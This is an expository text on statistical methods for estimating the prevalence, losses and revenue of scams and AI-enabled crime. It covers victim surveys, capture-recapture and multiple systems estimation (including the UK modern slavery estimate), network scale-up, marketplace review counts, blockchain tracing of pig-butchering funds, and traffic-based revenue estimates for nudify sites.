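| People surveyed | 1,000 | 1,180 |
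| Lost money | 225 (22.5%) | 90 (7.6%) |
| Average loss | NZ$3,352 | NZ$1,623 |
| Adults affected, scaled up | 904,621 | 310,126 |
| Total | NZ$3.03 billion | NZ$503.5 million |

Scammers were still active, as 83% of adults had encountered a scam, compared with 82% the year before. In 2025 Netsafe's chief executive had written that three years of research showed scams growing more common and more costly, but that trend ended as soon as the survey questions improved.

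GASA gives a 95% confidence interval for the 2026 total of NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million, or about 49% either way. Uncertainty about the number of victims, 90 among 1,180 people, would alone give about 20% either way, so most of the interval comes from the spread in the amounts they lost. The interval covers only sampling error, and the previous year's estimate is four times its upper limit.

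The lower figure, 8% of adults losing money, is probably nearer the truth because it fits the official crime survey and 23% doesn't. But the estimate of money lost may now be too low. GASA compares everyone's typed amount with the range they chose, but it asks only people who claim larger losses to confirm or change their answers, so someone who understates a loss at both steps isn't asked to check it. The income rule affects retired people most, because they can lose savings worth many years of income in one fraud. GASA deserves some credit for publishing a method that cut its own headline figures, the opposite of what Reuter saw in the drug agencies.

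Simple mistakes are also possible with the new method. GASA's worked example for France multiplies 2,901,896 victims by an average loss of €1,573 and gives €4,654,687,678. The correct answer is about €4.56 billion. Somebody seems to have swapped two digits, which added about €90 million.

### Asking about AI

In 2026, 49% of New Zealand's scam victims learned they had been scammed only when a bank, relative or somebody else told them. People who didn't notice the scam are unlikely to know whether it used AI. A survey that asks "was AI used?" therefore measures how many victims believe it was.

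Suppose a survey of 10,000 people includes 500 who have lost money to scams. Offenders used AI against 100 of them, but only 30 of those 100 victims suspect it. Of the other 400, 80 wrongly blame AI because they have read about it in the news. In total, 110 victims will say AI was used, which is close to the true 100, but 80 of the 110 are wrong.

A better questionnaire asks about things the victim saw or heard, and leaves it to the researchers to judge whether AI was involved.

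| Weak question | Better questions |
|---|---|
| Did the caller use a cloned voice? | Did you recognise the voice? Whose was it? How long did you talk? Has that person since told you they didn't call? |
| Was the video a deepfake? | Could you see the person's face while they spoke? Did they answer questions you asked? Where did the video appear? |
| Did a chatbot write the messages? | How quickly did replies come, and at what hours? Do you still have them? |

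The researchers then apply a written rule, much as the Crime Survey's staff do when they classify offences. They might record a "probable cloned voice" when the victim talked for at least a minute with someone who sounded like a particular relative, and the relative later denied calling. A call from a human mimic could still meet that rule, but the rule stays the same from year to year, whatever is in the news. Fast replies are weaker evidence of AI use, because a gang working in shifts can also answer quickly at any hour.

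Saved messages are more useful for detecting AI-generated audio and images than AI-generated text. An expert can examine a voicemail or video for signs of synthesis, though they will sometimes miss fakes or flag genuine recordings. There is seldom a reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short message. Most phone calls leave no recording. Victims who keep evidence may also differ from those who delete it, so researchers should publish how many respondents had kept any.

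Follow-up interviews work best when they include some of the people whose answers gave no hint of AI, since the missed cases are in that group. Suppose that 40 of the same 500 victims describe a familiar voice or face and 460 don't. Interviewers talk at length to all 40 and to a random fifth of the rest, 92 people. They find good evidence of AI in 20 of the 40 and in six of the 92. Each of the six represents five people, so the estimate is 20 + 30 = 50 victims, or 10% of the 500. Following up only the 40 would have given 20. Because the additional 30 are estimated from only six cases, the confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 27 to 73. Even so, this method gives a range based on evidence, which asking victims "was AI used?" does not.

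Researchers can also measure directly how often people answer carelessly by adding an invented scam to the list, such as a loss through a payment app that doesn't exist. If 2% of respondents say it happened to them, a finding that 2% of adults have lost money to a cloned voice is no evidence that anybody has.

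## Estimating from overlapping lists and personal networks

Surveys work badly for crimes that are rare or that victims hide. Two other methods don't require people to admit their own losses. One is to compare lists of victims that banks, police and charities already hold, and the other is to ask people about their acquaintances.

### Two lists

Biologists call the first method capture-recapture and use it to count fish. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

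Lists of victims can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a bank has a list of 1,000 victims of impostors, the police have a list of 800, and 40 people are on both. The police therefore heard from 4% of the victims on the bank's list. If they heard from 4% of all victims, their 800 names imply a total of 800 ÷ 0.04 = 20,000. In general:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

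This is the same correction used for unreported crime, with the reporting rate taken from the bank's list. The number of matches could have been somewhat higher or lower than 40 by chance, which gives a 95% interval of about 15,000 to 28,000.

Doubts about the method are almost as old as its use. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet recommended a version for population counts in the 1820s and dropped it after a critic questioned its assumptions, as Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, recount. There are four assumptions:

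- The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same victims, from the same place and period.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other.
- All victims have an equal chance of being on a given list. (It is enough for this to hold for one of the two lists.)
- The matches are correct.

In each row of the table, one assumption fails. The lists still have 1,000 and 800 names with 40 apparent matches, so the formula gives 20,000 every time.

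| What has gone wrong | True total |
|---|---|
| Victims on the bank's list are twice as likely as the average victim to be on the police list | 40,000 |
| Victims on the bank's list are half as likely as the average victim to be on the police list | 10,000 |
| Clerks found only half of the true matches | 10,000 |
| A fifth of the bank's cases fall outside the period that the police list covers | 16,000 |
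| 1,000 victims of large frauds are 16 times as likely as the other victims to be on each list | 65,000 |

The 40,000 is plausible if a bank tells its customers to call the police. If the bank instead refunds them quickly, they have less reason to report, which could produce the opposite error.

The 65,000 victims fall into two groups. Of the 1,000 victims of large frauds, 200 are on the bank's list, 160 are on the police list and 32 are on both. Of the 64,000 victims of small frauds, 800 are on the bank's list, 640 are on the police list and eight are on both. The lists are independent within each group, but most of the people on both lists are victims of large frauds, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. An analyst who knew how much each person had lost could apply the formula to each group separately and get the right answer. Binette and Steorts prove that if some victims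 are more visible than others to both organisations, a two-list estimate will be too low.

Matching also raises a privacy problem, because banks can't simply hand customers' names to researchers. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a code that researchers used in studies of hidden groups in New York. The code records only whether each digit of a phone number is odd or even and whether it is below five. Researchers can compare the codes without holding the numbers, but different numbers can share a code. Seven digits give 16,384 possible codes, so comparing a list of 1,000 people with a list of 800 would produce about 49 matches by chance, more than the 40 real ones. A longer code reduces the false matches but reveals more about each person.

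### Adding a third list

Nobody can tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. A third list gives some evidence. Suppose a charity's helpline has 2,000 names, and the three lists overlap like this:

| Lists the victim is on | Victims |
|---|---|
| Bank only | 912 |
| Police only | 722 |
| Helpline only | 1,912 |
| Bank and police only | 38 |
| Bank and helpline only | 48 |
| Police and helpline only | 38 |
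| All three | 2 |
| None | Unknown |

The two-list formula gives 20,000 for the bank and the police, but 40,000 when either is paired with the helpline. The obvious explanation is that the bank sends customers to the police, which makes 20,000 too low. Another explanation fits the counts equally well: the total is 20,000, and people who had dealt with the bank or the police were less likely to call the helpline. The analyst has to know how the organisations work to choose between them.

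The usual approach, multiple systems estimation, allows for a link between any two lists. With three lists, it assumes only that the link between two of them, measured as a ratio of odds, is equally strong among people on the third list and people off it. The formula is then:

victims on no list = (all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Here that is (2 × 912 × 722 × 1,912) ÷ (38 × 48 × 38) = 36,328. Adding the 3,672 known victims gives 40,000.

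The assumption is weaker than independence, but nobody can test it, because that would require knowing how many victims appear on no list. Whitehead stresses in *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption* that every version of the method needs an assumption of this kind.

The result can also depend on very few people. If a clerk notices that one caller on the helpline's list is also among the 38 people on the bank and police lists, the number on all three rises from two to three, and the estimated total rises from 40,000 to about 59,600.

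### The modern slavery estimate

In 2014 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used this method to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery, meaning exploitation through threats, violence or deception. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explains the calculation. The National Crime Agency had information from more than 100 organisations on 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Its analysts gave each person an anonymous number and grouped the organisations into six lists: local authorities, charities, police forces, the agency itself, other government bodies and the general public. When the police and agency lists are counted as one, only 221 people were on more than one list.

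Bales and colleagues first assumed that the lists were independent, then added links between pairs of lists one at a time until the next link was not statistically significant. In the five-list version, people were about 4.6 times as likely to appear on both the local authority and charity lists as they would be if those lists were independent, perhaps because the two refer people to each other. Cases reported by the public rarely matched other lists, and many lacked the details needed for matching. The estimate was 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,889 to 13,063.

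Later researchers tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same cases. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues opposed the method in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019). Bernard Silverman, who had made the original estimate, defended it but also found instabilities in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019).

| Analysis of the 2,744 cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
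|---|---|---|
| Original: add links between pairs one at a time | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| Include all ten possible links between pairs (Whitehead and colleagues) | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Start with links among pairs and trios, then drop the least useful (Whitehead and colleagues) | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
| Average over many patterns of links (Silverman) | 23,000 | 10,400 to 33,300 |
| Same averaging, without the general public's list (Silverman) | 11,400 | 9,500 to 13,500 |

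Whitehead and colleagues also tested the original procedure on artificial data. They set the number of unseen victims at 8,432, generated 10,000 sets of lists and ran the procedure on each. Its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time, and its average estimate was 12,193. The intervals were too narrow because the procedure uses the data to choose which links to include, then calculates the uncertainty as if they had been fixed in advance. With all ten links included, the intervals contained the true number 94.4% of the time, but they were much wider.

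Silverman found that merging the two smallest lists in similar Dutch data raised the estimate from 60,300 to 146,000. His new method was more stable, though not perfectly stable, and gave about 11,000 to 14,000 for Britain. He attributed the much higher British estimates mostly to the general public's list, because they disappeared when he left it out.

The defenders replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). According to their critics' summary in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), the defenders argued that the method was widely accepted, and that objecting to choosing a model from the data would rule out statistical modelling in general. They also thought the artificial data should have left out the four links for which the original analysis had found no significant evidence.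 Whitehead and colleagues answered that a sound method should work whichever links exist.

The critics have the stronger argument about the intervals, and some of the defenders' own work supports it. Silverman, Vincent and a colleague developed a way to widen the intervals to allow for the choice of links. In one of their tests, the unadjusted intervals contained the true value 61.4% of the time. In a different test, the adjusted intervals contained it 90% of the time. The adjusted interval for Britain is 9,300 to 14,300. But the adjustment can't help if links among three lists matter, and the 2,744 cases are too few to tell whether they do.

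Binette and Steorts checked the method against known totals. They treated the people on one list as a whole population, hid that list, and estimated its size from the others. For example, 94 people were on the British local authorities' list and 40 of them were also on other lists, so a good method should estimate a total of about 94 from the data on those 40. The best method's intervals contained the true total 90% of the time, and its estimates were about 16% too low on average. Binette and Steorts called the results highly encouraging, but warned that the tests were small and couldn't reflect how people on no list differ from the rest.

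But when they applied the same method to all the British data, it gave a narrow interval that "appears to be a fluke". Adding or removing a few cases widened it to between about 11,000 and 33,000. They also calculated that if three quarters of victims are on no list, fairly modest differences in how visible victims are can halve the estimate, and using more than three lists hardly helps.

In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method (quoted in Whitehead and colleagues), and its *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) concluded that no suitable method existed. Some researchers still disagree. An article in Policing Insight argues that officials could produce a new estimate if they stopped merging repeat referrals of the same person into one record, because merging removes the overlaps.

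Whitehead and colleagues suggested using the number of recorded victims to follow trends instead. That is simpler, but it has the same weakness as all complaint data. Officials received 23,411 referrals of potential victims in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Modern slavery National Referral Mechanism and Duty to Notify statistics UK* (2026). That is more than eight times the 2,744 victims known in 2013, and about double the 2014 estimate of all victims, known and unknown. Much of the increase could come from wider definitions and more frequent referral rather than more victims. The 2014 calculation showed that known victims were probably a minority, but the data did not justify an interval as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000.

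### Asking people whom they know

A survey of 2,000 adults may include only a few victims of a rare crime, but those adults know hundreds of thousands of other people. The network scale-up method asks them how many victims they know and treats their acquaintances as the sample:

estimated victims = population × (victims respondents know ÷ people respondents know)

*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2016) gives the example of a sample with 100,000 acquaintances, 5,000 of whom inject drugs, which leads to an estimate that 5% of the population injects drugs.

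Few people can say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers ask how many people they know in groups of known size. If a country has 50 million adults and 500,000 of them are teachers, someone who knows three teachers probably knows about 300 adults. Researchers use several groups because one gives only a rough answer. Suppose the 2,000 respondents know 300 adults each, or 600,000 in total, and report that 1,200 of these lost money to a fake phone call last year. That is 0.2%, which would mean 100,000 victims among the country's adults.

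The basic method assumes that people mix at random, know which of their acquaintances are victims, and remember accurately. Fraud victims often tell hardly anyone, which breaks the second assumption. If only 75 of a typical victim's 300 acquaintances know what happened, respondents will miss three quarters of the cases, and an estimate of 100,000 victims would mean a true total of 400,000.

Feehan and Salganik's correction starts from simple accounting. Whenever a respondent counts a victim, some victim is being counted, so the total number of reports must equal the number of victims multiplied by the average number of people who would report each one. Dividing gives:

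victims = total reports ÷ average number of people who would report each victim

Scaling the 1,200 reports from 2,000 respondents up to 50 million adults gives 30 million reports. Dividing by the number of people who would report each victim gives 100,000 victims if that number is 300, and 400,000 if it is only 75. The formula works even if people don't mix at random and many of a victim's friends don't know what happened.

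Researchers have to interview victims to learn that the average is 75. A victim can't easily say how many people know about the fraud, so the interviewer asks, for example, how many teachers she knows and how many of them know about it. People in the chosen groups must be about as likely to know as the victim's other acquaintances. Feehan and Salganik point out that drug treatment counsellors would be a poor choice for a study of drug injectors. Bank staff would be a poor choice for a study of fraud for the same reason.

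Having to interview victims removes much of the method's appeal, which is that researchers need no access to the hidden group (Crawford, Wu and Heimer, 2015, *Hidden population size estimation from respondent-driven sampling*). It also brings back the problem of victims who stay silent. Suppose half of the 400,000 victims have told nobody and would never agree to an interview, while 150 people know about each of the others. Researchers would then find an average of 150 instead of the true 75, and their estimate would fall to 200,000.

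False reports make the estimate too high instead. If a fifth of the 30 million reports concern people who were never victims, the 400,000 should be 320,000. Gossip could easily produce errors of this size. Respondents are also even less likely than the friend who was targeted to know whether the impostor used AI.

### Which method suits which AI-enabled crime

Overlapping lists work better for counting scam websites and cryptocurrency wallets (the addresses to which victims send money) than for counting people, because web and wallet addresses are easy to match and comparing them raises few privacy problems. But agencies copy from each other, which can make the estimate too low. Suppose one agency lists 500 scam sites, another lists 400, and 100 are on both, which gives an estimated total of 2,000. If the second agency copied 80 of the shared sites from the first, it found only 320 by itself,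 20 of which match, and the estimate rises to about 8,000. Agencies using this method should therefore record who found each site and when.

Sites also disappear quickly, so the population isn't closed. Comparing this week's list with last week's gives too few matches and too high a total for any one day. Silverman, in *Modern Slavery Research*, describes unfinished work with Rowland Seymour on the same problem in reports of online child sexual abuse, where internet addresses drop in and out of use, sometimes because someone has detected and blocked them. They are combining overlapping lists with a model of how addresses come and go. A simpler remedy is to compare only the sites that each agency found online on the same day. Both methods estimate the number of addresses, and one gang may run thousands of them.

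To count victims of AI-enabled fraud, an analyst could match only the bank and police cases labelled as AI, but cases labelled that way by mistake distort the total. Suppose a fifth of the names on each list in the first example were mislabelled, and none of those people were on both lists. The correct lists would have 800 and 640 names, still with 40 matches, and the total would be 12,800 instead of 20,000. Missed labels would not bias the total if the bank and the police missed cases independently, because the smaller lists and the smaller overlap would cancel out. But both will tend to miss the same people, those who never suspected AI, and this makes the total too low. It is safer to match all fraud victims and estimate the AI share separately. The result is still a number of people, and multiplying it by an average loss to get a sum of money is risky because losses have a heavy tail.

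Neither method counts victims who are too ashamed to tell anyone. A teenager blackmailed with a fake nude may hide it from friends, parents and police, and so appear on no list and in no respondent's answer. Sexual deepfakes that circulate in a school are different, because classmates may know about a picture before the person in it does. Researchers could ask pupils how many others at their school appear in such pictures, though rumours would add false reports. Feehan and Salganik's correction would be hard to apply, since a victim who hasn't heard about the picture can't say who has seen it. Classmates also can't report pictures that an offender keeps to himself.

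## Measuring sellers, payments and revenue

Offenders who want money have to advertise, take payments and move what they earn, and each step leaves traces even if no victim comes forward. An estimator can count a seller's customer reviews, add up payments on a public ledger, or multiply a website's number of visitors by their average spending. All of these methods estimate criminal revenue, which must not be added to victims' losses. Economists mostly lack good data on prices or quantities in illegal trades, as *Illegal markets* points out, but these traces can supply some.

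### Reviews as a record of sales

Silk Road was an online marketplace, mostly for drugs, that opened in February 2011. Customers reached it through Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to what, and paid in the cryptocurrency Bitcoin. The site required buyers to leave feedback, and Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, used that feedback as a stand-in for sales:

1. A program visited the site almost every day from 3 February to 24 July 2012 and copied the price and reviews of every item it could find. Each visit took about 14 hours.
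2. For each item, Christin multiplied the number of reviews from the previous 29 days by the item's average price over those days.
3. He added up all the items and divided by 29 to get average daily sales.
4. He converted the result from bitcoins to dollars.

For example, an item with 58 reviews in 29 days and an average price of $40 adds $80 a day. Sales across the site came to $1.22 million a month, or nearly $15 million a year. The site's operators took about 7.4% of that in commission, roughly $92,000 a month.

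Christin listed likely errors in both directions. Sellers could inflate the estimate by reviewing themselves from fake buyer accounts, but he thought this was rare because users exposed such sellers on the site's forums. Some buyers wrote a review when they paid and replaced it when the goods arrived, so a program that looks for new text counts the sale twice. Other errors make the estimate too low. Buyers left one review per order, however many units it contained, and sellers could hide listings from everyone except invited customers. Christin concluded that his figure was probably a lower bound.

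The method also depends on how a site displays its reviews. In March 2012 the operators removed the dates from reviews, which made the reviews useless for estimating sales. They restored the dates five days later, only because buyers complained.

Ten years later, Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, including Christin, tested the method in *Measurement by Proxy* (2022). They compared data copied from the public pages of Hansa, another marketplace of the same kind, with the site's database, which police had seized. Hansa's true revenue was $50 million, and the estimate from the public pages was about a quarter of that. Even with a reasonable schedule of visits, a researcher might miss 46% of what was on the site. If the missing part resembled the rest, the estimate would be too low by a factor of only 1.9. But the missed listings differed in price, popularity and type of goods, so scaling up by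 the missing share doesn't fix the error. In simulations, a single visit captured 14% of a site on average, and two visits captured 30%.

A factor of four for one market can't be applied to others, but it is a reason to be cautious about studies based on a few visits. Cuevas and colleagues suggest using the overlap between visits to estimate how much of a site a researcher has seen, which is the capture-recapture method again.

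For AI-enabled crime, reviews are most useful for estimating sales of tools, such as voice-cloning kits or chatbots without safeguards. Sellers often rent these out by the month, and a customer who renews may leave only one review. Suppose a service that costs $100 a month has 200 reviews. Counting one payment per review gives $20,000, but if the average reviewer paid for four months, revenue was $80,000. Fake reviews are probably a bigger problem than in 2012, because a language model can write hundreds of them in different styles.

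### Why asking prices mislead

Counting the goods on offer and multiplying by the asking price is quicker, but the result means little. Herley and Florêncio explain why in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, which examines the chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins in the 2000s. The security company Symantec had added up the asking prices of all the cards it saw there and reached $163 million, but it put their "potential worth" at $5.3 billion, 32 times as much. In one exchange, somebody valued 40,000 accounts holding $10 million at less than $500. Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell a card worth $2,000 for 50 cents.

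Their answer is that many sellers were cheats, known on the channels as rippers, who took the money and delivered nothing. A buyer had no way to tell them from honest thieves, or to know whether a seller had already sold the same card to ten other people. The economist George Akerlof had described this problem with used cars, and the argument takes only a few lines:

- The quality of the goods, *q*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*. Every item could therefore change hands to the benefit of both.
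- Buyers can't see the quality. At a price *p*, only sellers whose goods are worth *p* or less offer them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2.
- Buyers will pay 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* for goods of that average quality. That is less than *p*, whatever *p* is, so nobody buys.

The model explains how a market can have many advertisements and very little trade, although the real channels did not shut down completely. Competent criminals avoided the rippers by dealing elsewhere with partners they already knew. A total based on asking prices therefore includes goods that didn't exist or that nobody bought, and leaves out the private deals where most of the money probably was.

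An advertisement for a criminal chatbot at $200 a month shows only the seller's asking price. The product may not exist, or it may be an ordinary chatbot under another name. It may also steal from the buyer, as some phishing kits sold on the old channels did by secretly sending the stolen passwords to the kit's author. The number of such advertisements is a fair measure of interest in AI among would-be criminals, but estimating revenue requires evidence of completed sales.

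### Adding up payments on a public ledger

Bitcoin payments provide that evidence, because anyone can read the ledger on which they are recorded, the blockchain. Each entry gives the amount, the time, and the addresses that sent and received the money. An address works like a bank account that anyone can open without giving a name. To estimate a gang's revenue, researchers usually take these steps:

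1. Collect "seed" addresses that are known to belong to the gang, for example from ransom notes or victims' reports.
2. Look for more of the gang's addresses. If two addresses pay jointly in one transaction, they probably have the same owner, since the payer needs the secret keys to both.
3. Remove deposits that have nothing to do with the crime.
4. Add up the remaining deposits, converting each at that day's exchange rate.

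Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, ran 15 versions of this procedure on the same target and found that it can greatly overestimate or underestimate revenue. It underestimates when researchers don't know most of the addresses. The clearest case is DeadBolt, a gang that locked people's storage devices and demanded a ransom. From 34 addresses that internet scanning services had found, Gomez and colleagues would have put its revenue at $63,000. But DeadBolt delivered the unlocking keys through the blockchain, and by following those deliveries they found nearly all the payments, worth $2.47 million, or 39 times as much. The typical gang is less well documented than DeadBolt, with only one known address, and the second step found no more addresses for 40% of the 141 groups they studied.

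The procedure overestimates when a seed address belongs to an exchange, a company where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange controls the addresses of all its customers, so the second step can wrongly count thousands or even millions of unrelated people as part of the gang.

### Forty-six per cent or three

Estimates of illegal activity across all of Bitcoin differ even more. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, linked 46% of transactions, worth around $76 billion a year, to illegal activity. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of volume.

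Foley and colleagues began with about six million users who had paid or been paid by darknet markets (sites like Silk Road), plus a much smaller number identified from police seizures and forum posts. Together these users accounted for 32% of transactions. To find other illegal users, they sorted all users into a legal and an illegal group, moved anyone who traded disproportionately with the other group, and repeated this until nobody moved. Their second method was a statistical model of how illegal users behave, which allowed for police not catching people at random.

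| | Foley and colleagues | Makarov and Schoar |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2009 to April 2017 | 2015 to May 2021 |
| What counts as illegal | All payments by users judged to be mainly illegal | Payments to identified illegal services and scams, with gambling added |
| Payments to and from exchanges | Left out | Included |
| Addresses that only pass money along | Not separated from real users | Removed |
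| Result | 46% of transactions, 23% of dollar value | Under 3% of volume |

Part of the gap comes from comparing different units. Illegal users made many small payments, so their share of payments by value is half their share by number. Makarov and Schoar attribute the rest mainly to the treatment of exchanges and pass-through addresses. An invented example shows how much these two choices can matter. Suppose real payments total $1,000, of which $800 goes to or from exchanges, $170 pays for legal goods and $30 pays for drugs.

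- With everything included, the illegal share is 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%.
- Without the exchanges, it is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%.
- If the drug money also passes through one extra address to hide its origin, and the analyst counts that address as another illegal user, the share becomes 60 ÷ 230 = 26%.

The amount of drugs sold is the same in all three. It was reasonable for Foley and colleagues to leave out exchanges, because they were measuring trade in goods and services, and people who swap bitcoins for dollars aren't buying either. Counting pass-through addresses is harder to defend, because it makes crime look bigger whenever criminals take more trouble to hide. The illegal share also depends on the dates covered, since Foley and colleagues found that it had been falling since 2016 as speculators bought in.

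The dollar amount matters more than the percentage for estimating the size of a criminal market. Foley and colleagues compared their $76 billion with the roughly $100 billion that Americans spend on illegal drugs each year. Hansa had $50 million in sales, so it would take about 1,500 markets of that size to reach $76 billion. Foley and colleagues had identified 17 darknet markets. Some were larger than Hansa, but the gap is too wide for sales on such markets to explain more than a small part of the total. The $76 billion is better read as all the money that certain users handled. For 2020, Makarov and Schoar estimated $1.6 billion for darknet markets and services, about $550 million for scams and $16 million for ransoms. These amounts are probably too low, since they cover only addresses that somebody had already identified.

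### The $75 billion scam network

The same dispute arose over "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends a stranger online, often over several months, and talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Many of the people who write the messages are captives in compounds in Southeast Asia. Griffin and Mei (2024), in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, collected addresses to which victims had sent money and followed the funds from one address to the next until they reached an account at an exchange. They then looked for other accounts that seemed to have the same owners. Between January 2020 and February 2024, these accounts received $75.3 billion.

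Some news coverage reported the money flowing into exchanges as money lost by victims. *Fortune* ran the headline *Pig butchering crypto scams nab over 75 billion* (2024), and *Time* reported that scammers had probably stolen that much from victims. In *More on Pig Butchering* (2024), DSHR's Blog objected that Griffin and Mei's paper doesn't say this. If a gang deposits $1 million at one exchange, withdraws it and deposits it at another, $2 million has flowed into exchanges but victims have lost only $1 million. The accounts may also receive money from other crimes, and Griffin and Mei found ransom payments among the flows.

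A later version of the paper discusses these problems and lists others that would make the total too low. The tracing started only from addresses that victims had reported, left out flows on some other blockchains, and stopped whenever the money reached a large address that couldn't be identified. On balance, the paper considers its estimate of flows through exchanges an undercount. That may be right, but the flows still don't measure what victims lost.

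The later version gives $27.8 billion a year for 2021 to 2023, with a range of $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion. The range comes from varying the tracing rules, chiefly the minimum size for an account to count as a scammer's. A minimum of $50,000 gives about $33 billion, and a minimum of $250,000 gives about $17 billion. The range therefore doesn't account for double counting or for addresses that nobody reported.

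The tracing company Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency scams in 2023 at $4.6 billion, a sixth of Griffin and Mei's figure for one kind of scam. As far as Griffin and Mei could tell, the company mostly counts money that enters addresses already tagged as criminal and doesn't follow it to related addresses. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Griffin owns a firm that investigates financial fraud and Chainalysis sells monitoring services to exchanges.

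### Why last year's total grows

Tracing totals for a given year tend to rise after publication, because victims and investigators keep finding addresses that were active that year. Griffin and Mei left 2024 out of their yearly average for this reason. Their first version found $75.3 billion over about 50 months, starting from 3,256 Ethereum addresses. The later version started from 4,512 addresses and found about $83 billion in 36 of those months, though changes in method may account for part of the increase.

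These delays can create a false trend. Suppose scammers take $10 billion every year, and a tracing company finds half of it by the time of its first report and 80% a year later. Its report on 2025 will give $5 billion for 2025 and a revised $8 billion for 2024, which looks like a fall of 38%. Each later report will show the same fall. Comparing first estimates with first estimates is better, provided the company hasn't become faster at finding addresses.

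A blockchain also doesn't record how a scammer persuaded the victim, so tracing alone can't separate AI-enabled scams from others. A later section examines the finding that scams that pay AI suppliers earn more.

### What "nudify" sites earn

Many nudify services are ordinary websites, which makes their traffic easier to estimate than their income. For the online publication Indicator, Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 such sites and produced what the article calls the first estimate of their overall turnover. Estimates from web traffic use this formula:

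yearly revenue = monthly visits × 12 × share of visits that end in a payment × average payment

Site visits are the best-documented input. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 120 million a year at that rate. The conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a payment, is much harder to find. The table shows what the ten sites' yearly revenue would be at several conversion rates and average payments, all invented for illustration.

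| Conversion rate | $10 payment | $20 payment | $40 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| 0.5% | $6 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| 1% | $12 million | $24 million | $48 million |

The total is proportional to the conversion rate. All three rates look reasonable for an online shop, but when they are combined with the three prices, the highest total is 16 times the lowest. A publication that gives a single "up to" figure has probably taken the highest total from a table like this one.

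Conversion rates vary so much between crimes that a rate is useful only if it comes from the same kind of site. About 0.7% of DeadBolt ransomware infections led to a payment, while Herley and Florêncio describe a spam campaign that made 28 sales from 350 million emails.

Visit counts are uncertain too. One person may visit several sites or the same site many times, some visits come from automated programs, and outsiders have to rely on estimates from web analytics companies. Tracking a single site can also mislead. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had more than twice as many visits in October 2025 as in an average month from December 2024 to May 2025. Over six months, visits to the ten leading sites together rose by only 4%, so most of Clothoff's extra visitors may have come from its rivals. Website traffic also leaves out apps. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026)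 reports that by June 2026 nudify apps no longer appeared in app-store searches for terms that had previously found them. Some of their users may have moved to websites, which would raise the estimate without any growth in the trade.

Operators also don't keep all the revenue. ISD describes affiliate programmes, in which sites pay a commission to people who send them visitors or paying customers. If a site takes in $12 million and pays 30% to affiliates, the operators keep $8.4 million before other costs.

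Payment companies have records of the number and size of payments, which could replace the guesswork. Lakatos found that some of the sites took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary. Google could also help, since 53 of the 85 sites let users sign in with a Google account. If a regulator obtained one site's records, it could calculate the conversion rate and apply it to similar sites, though large sites may have higher rates than small ones.

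### Checking supply against consumption

Drug researchers estimate the size of a market from both production and consumption. The UN analysts in the first section started from the opium harvest, and RAND's researchers started from the number of users and how much they take. Everything that people consume must first be produced, so if the two estimates are far apart, at least one is wrong. Reuter used this check when he questioned whether people could have smoked 35,000 tons of Mexican marijuana.

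Scams can be measured by what offenders receive or by what victims lose. Griffin and Mei found that $5.6 billion a year entered the scam networks from five exchanges that Americans and Europeans commonly use. They measured this money as it left the exchanges, before the gangs could move it around, so it is closer to a measure of victims' losses than the $27.8 billion is. Over the same three years, victims reported about $3.1 billion a year in investment fraud to the FBI. If that was only 6.7% of their losses, the reporting rate the FTC uses for large frauds, total losses would be about $46 billion a year, more than eight times what Griffin and Mei traced from those exchanges.

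The comparison is rough because the FBI's figure includes investment frauds that did not involve cryptocurrency, Griffin and Mei's includes European victims, and some victims paid by bank transfer or through other exchanges. Still, it is some evidence that people report large losses more often than the FTC's higher estimate assumes.

Griffin and Mei also made a rough estimate from the number of scammers. If 220,000 to 500,000 people work in the compounds, and each defrauds one victim a year of $210,760, the total is $46 billion to $105 billion. They call the calculation illustrative, and it has the same weakness as the old heroin figure, because nobody knows how many victims a worker finds in a year. The $210,760 is the average loss in a survey of 550 victims. Using the survey's median of $100,000 instead cuts the total by more than half.

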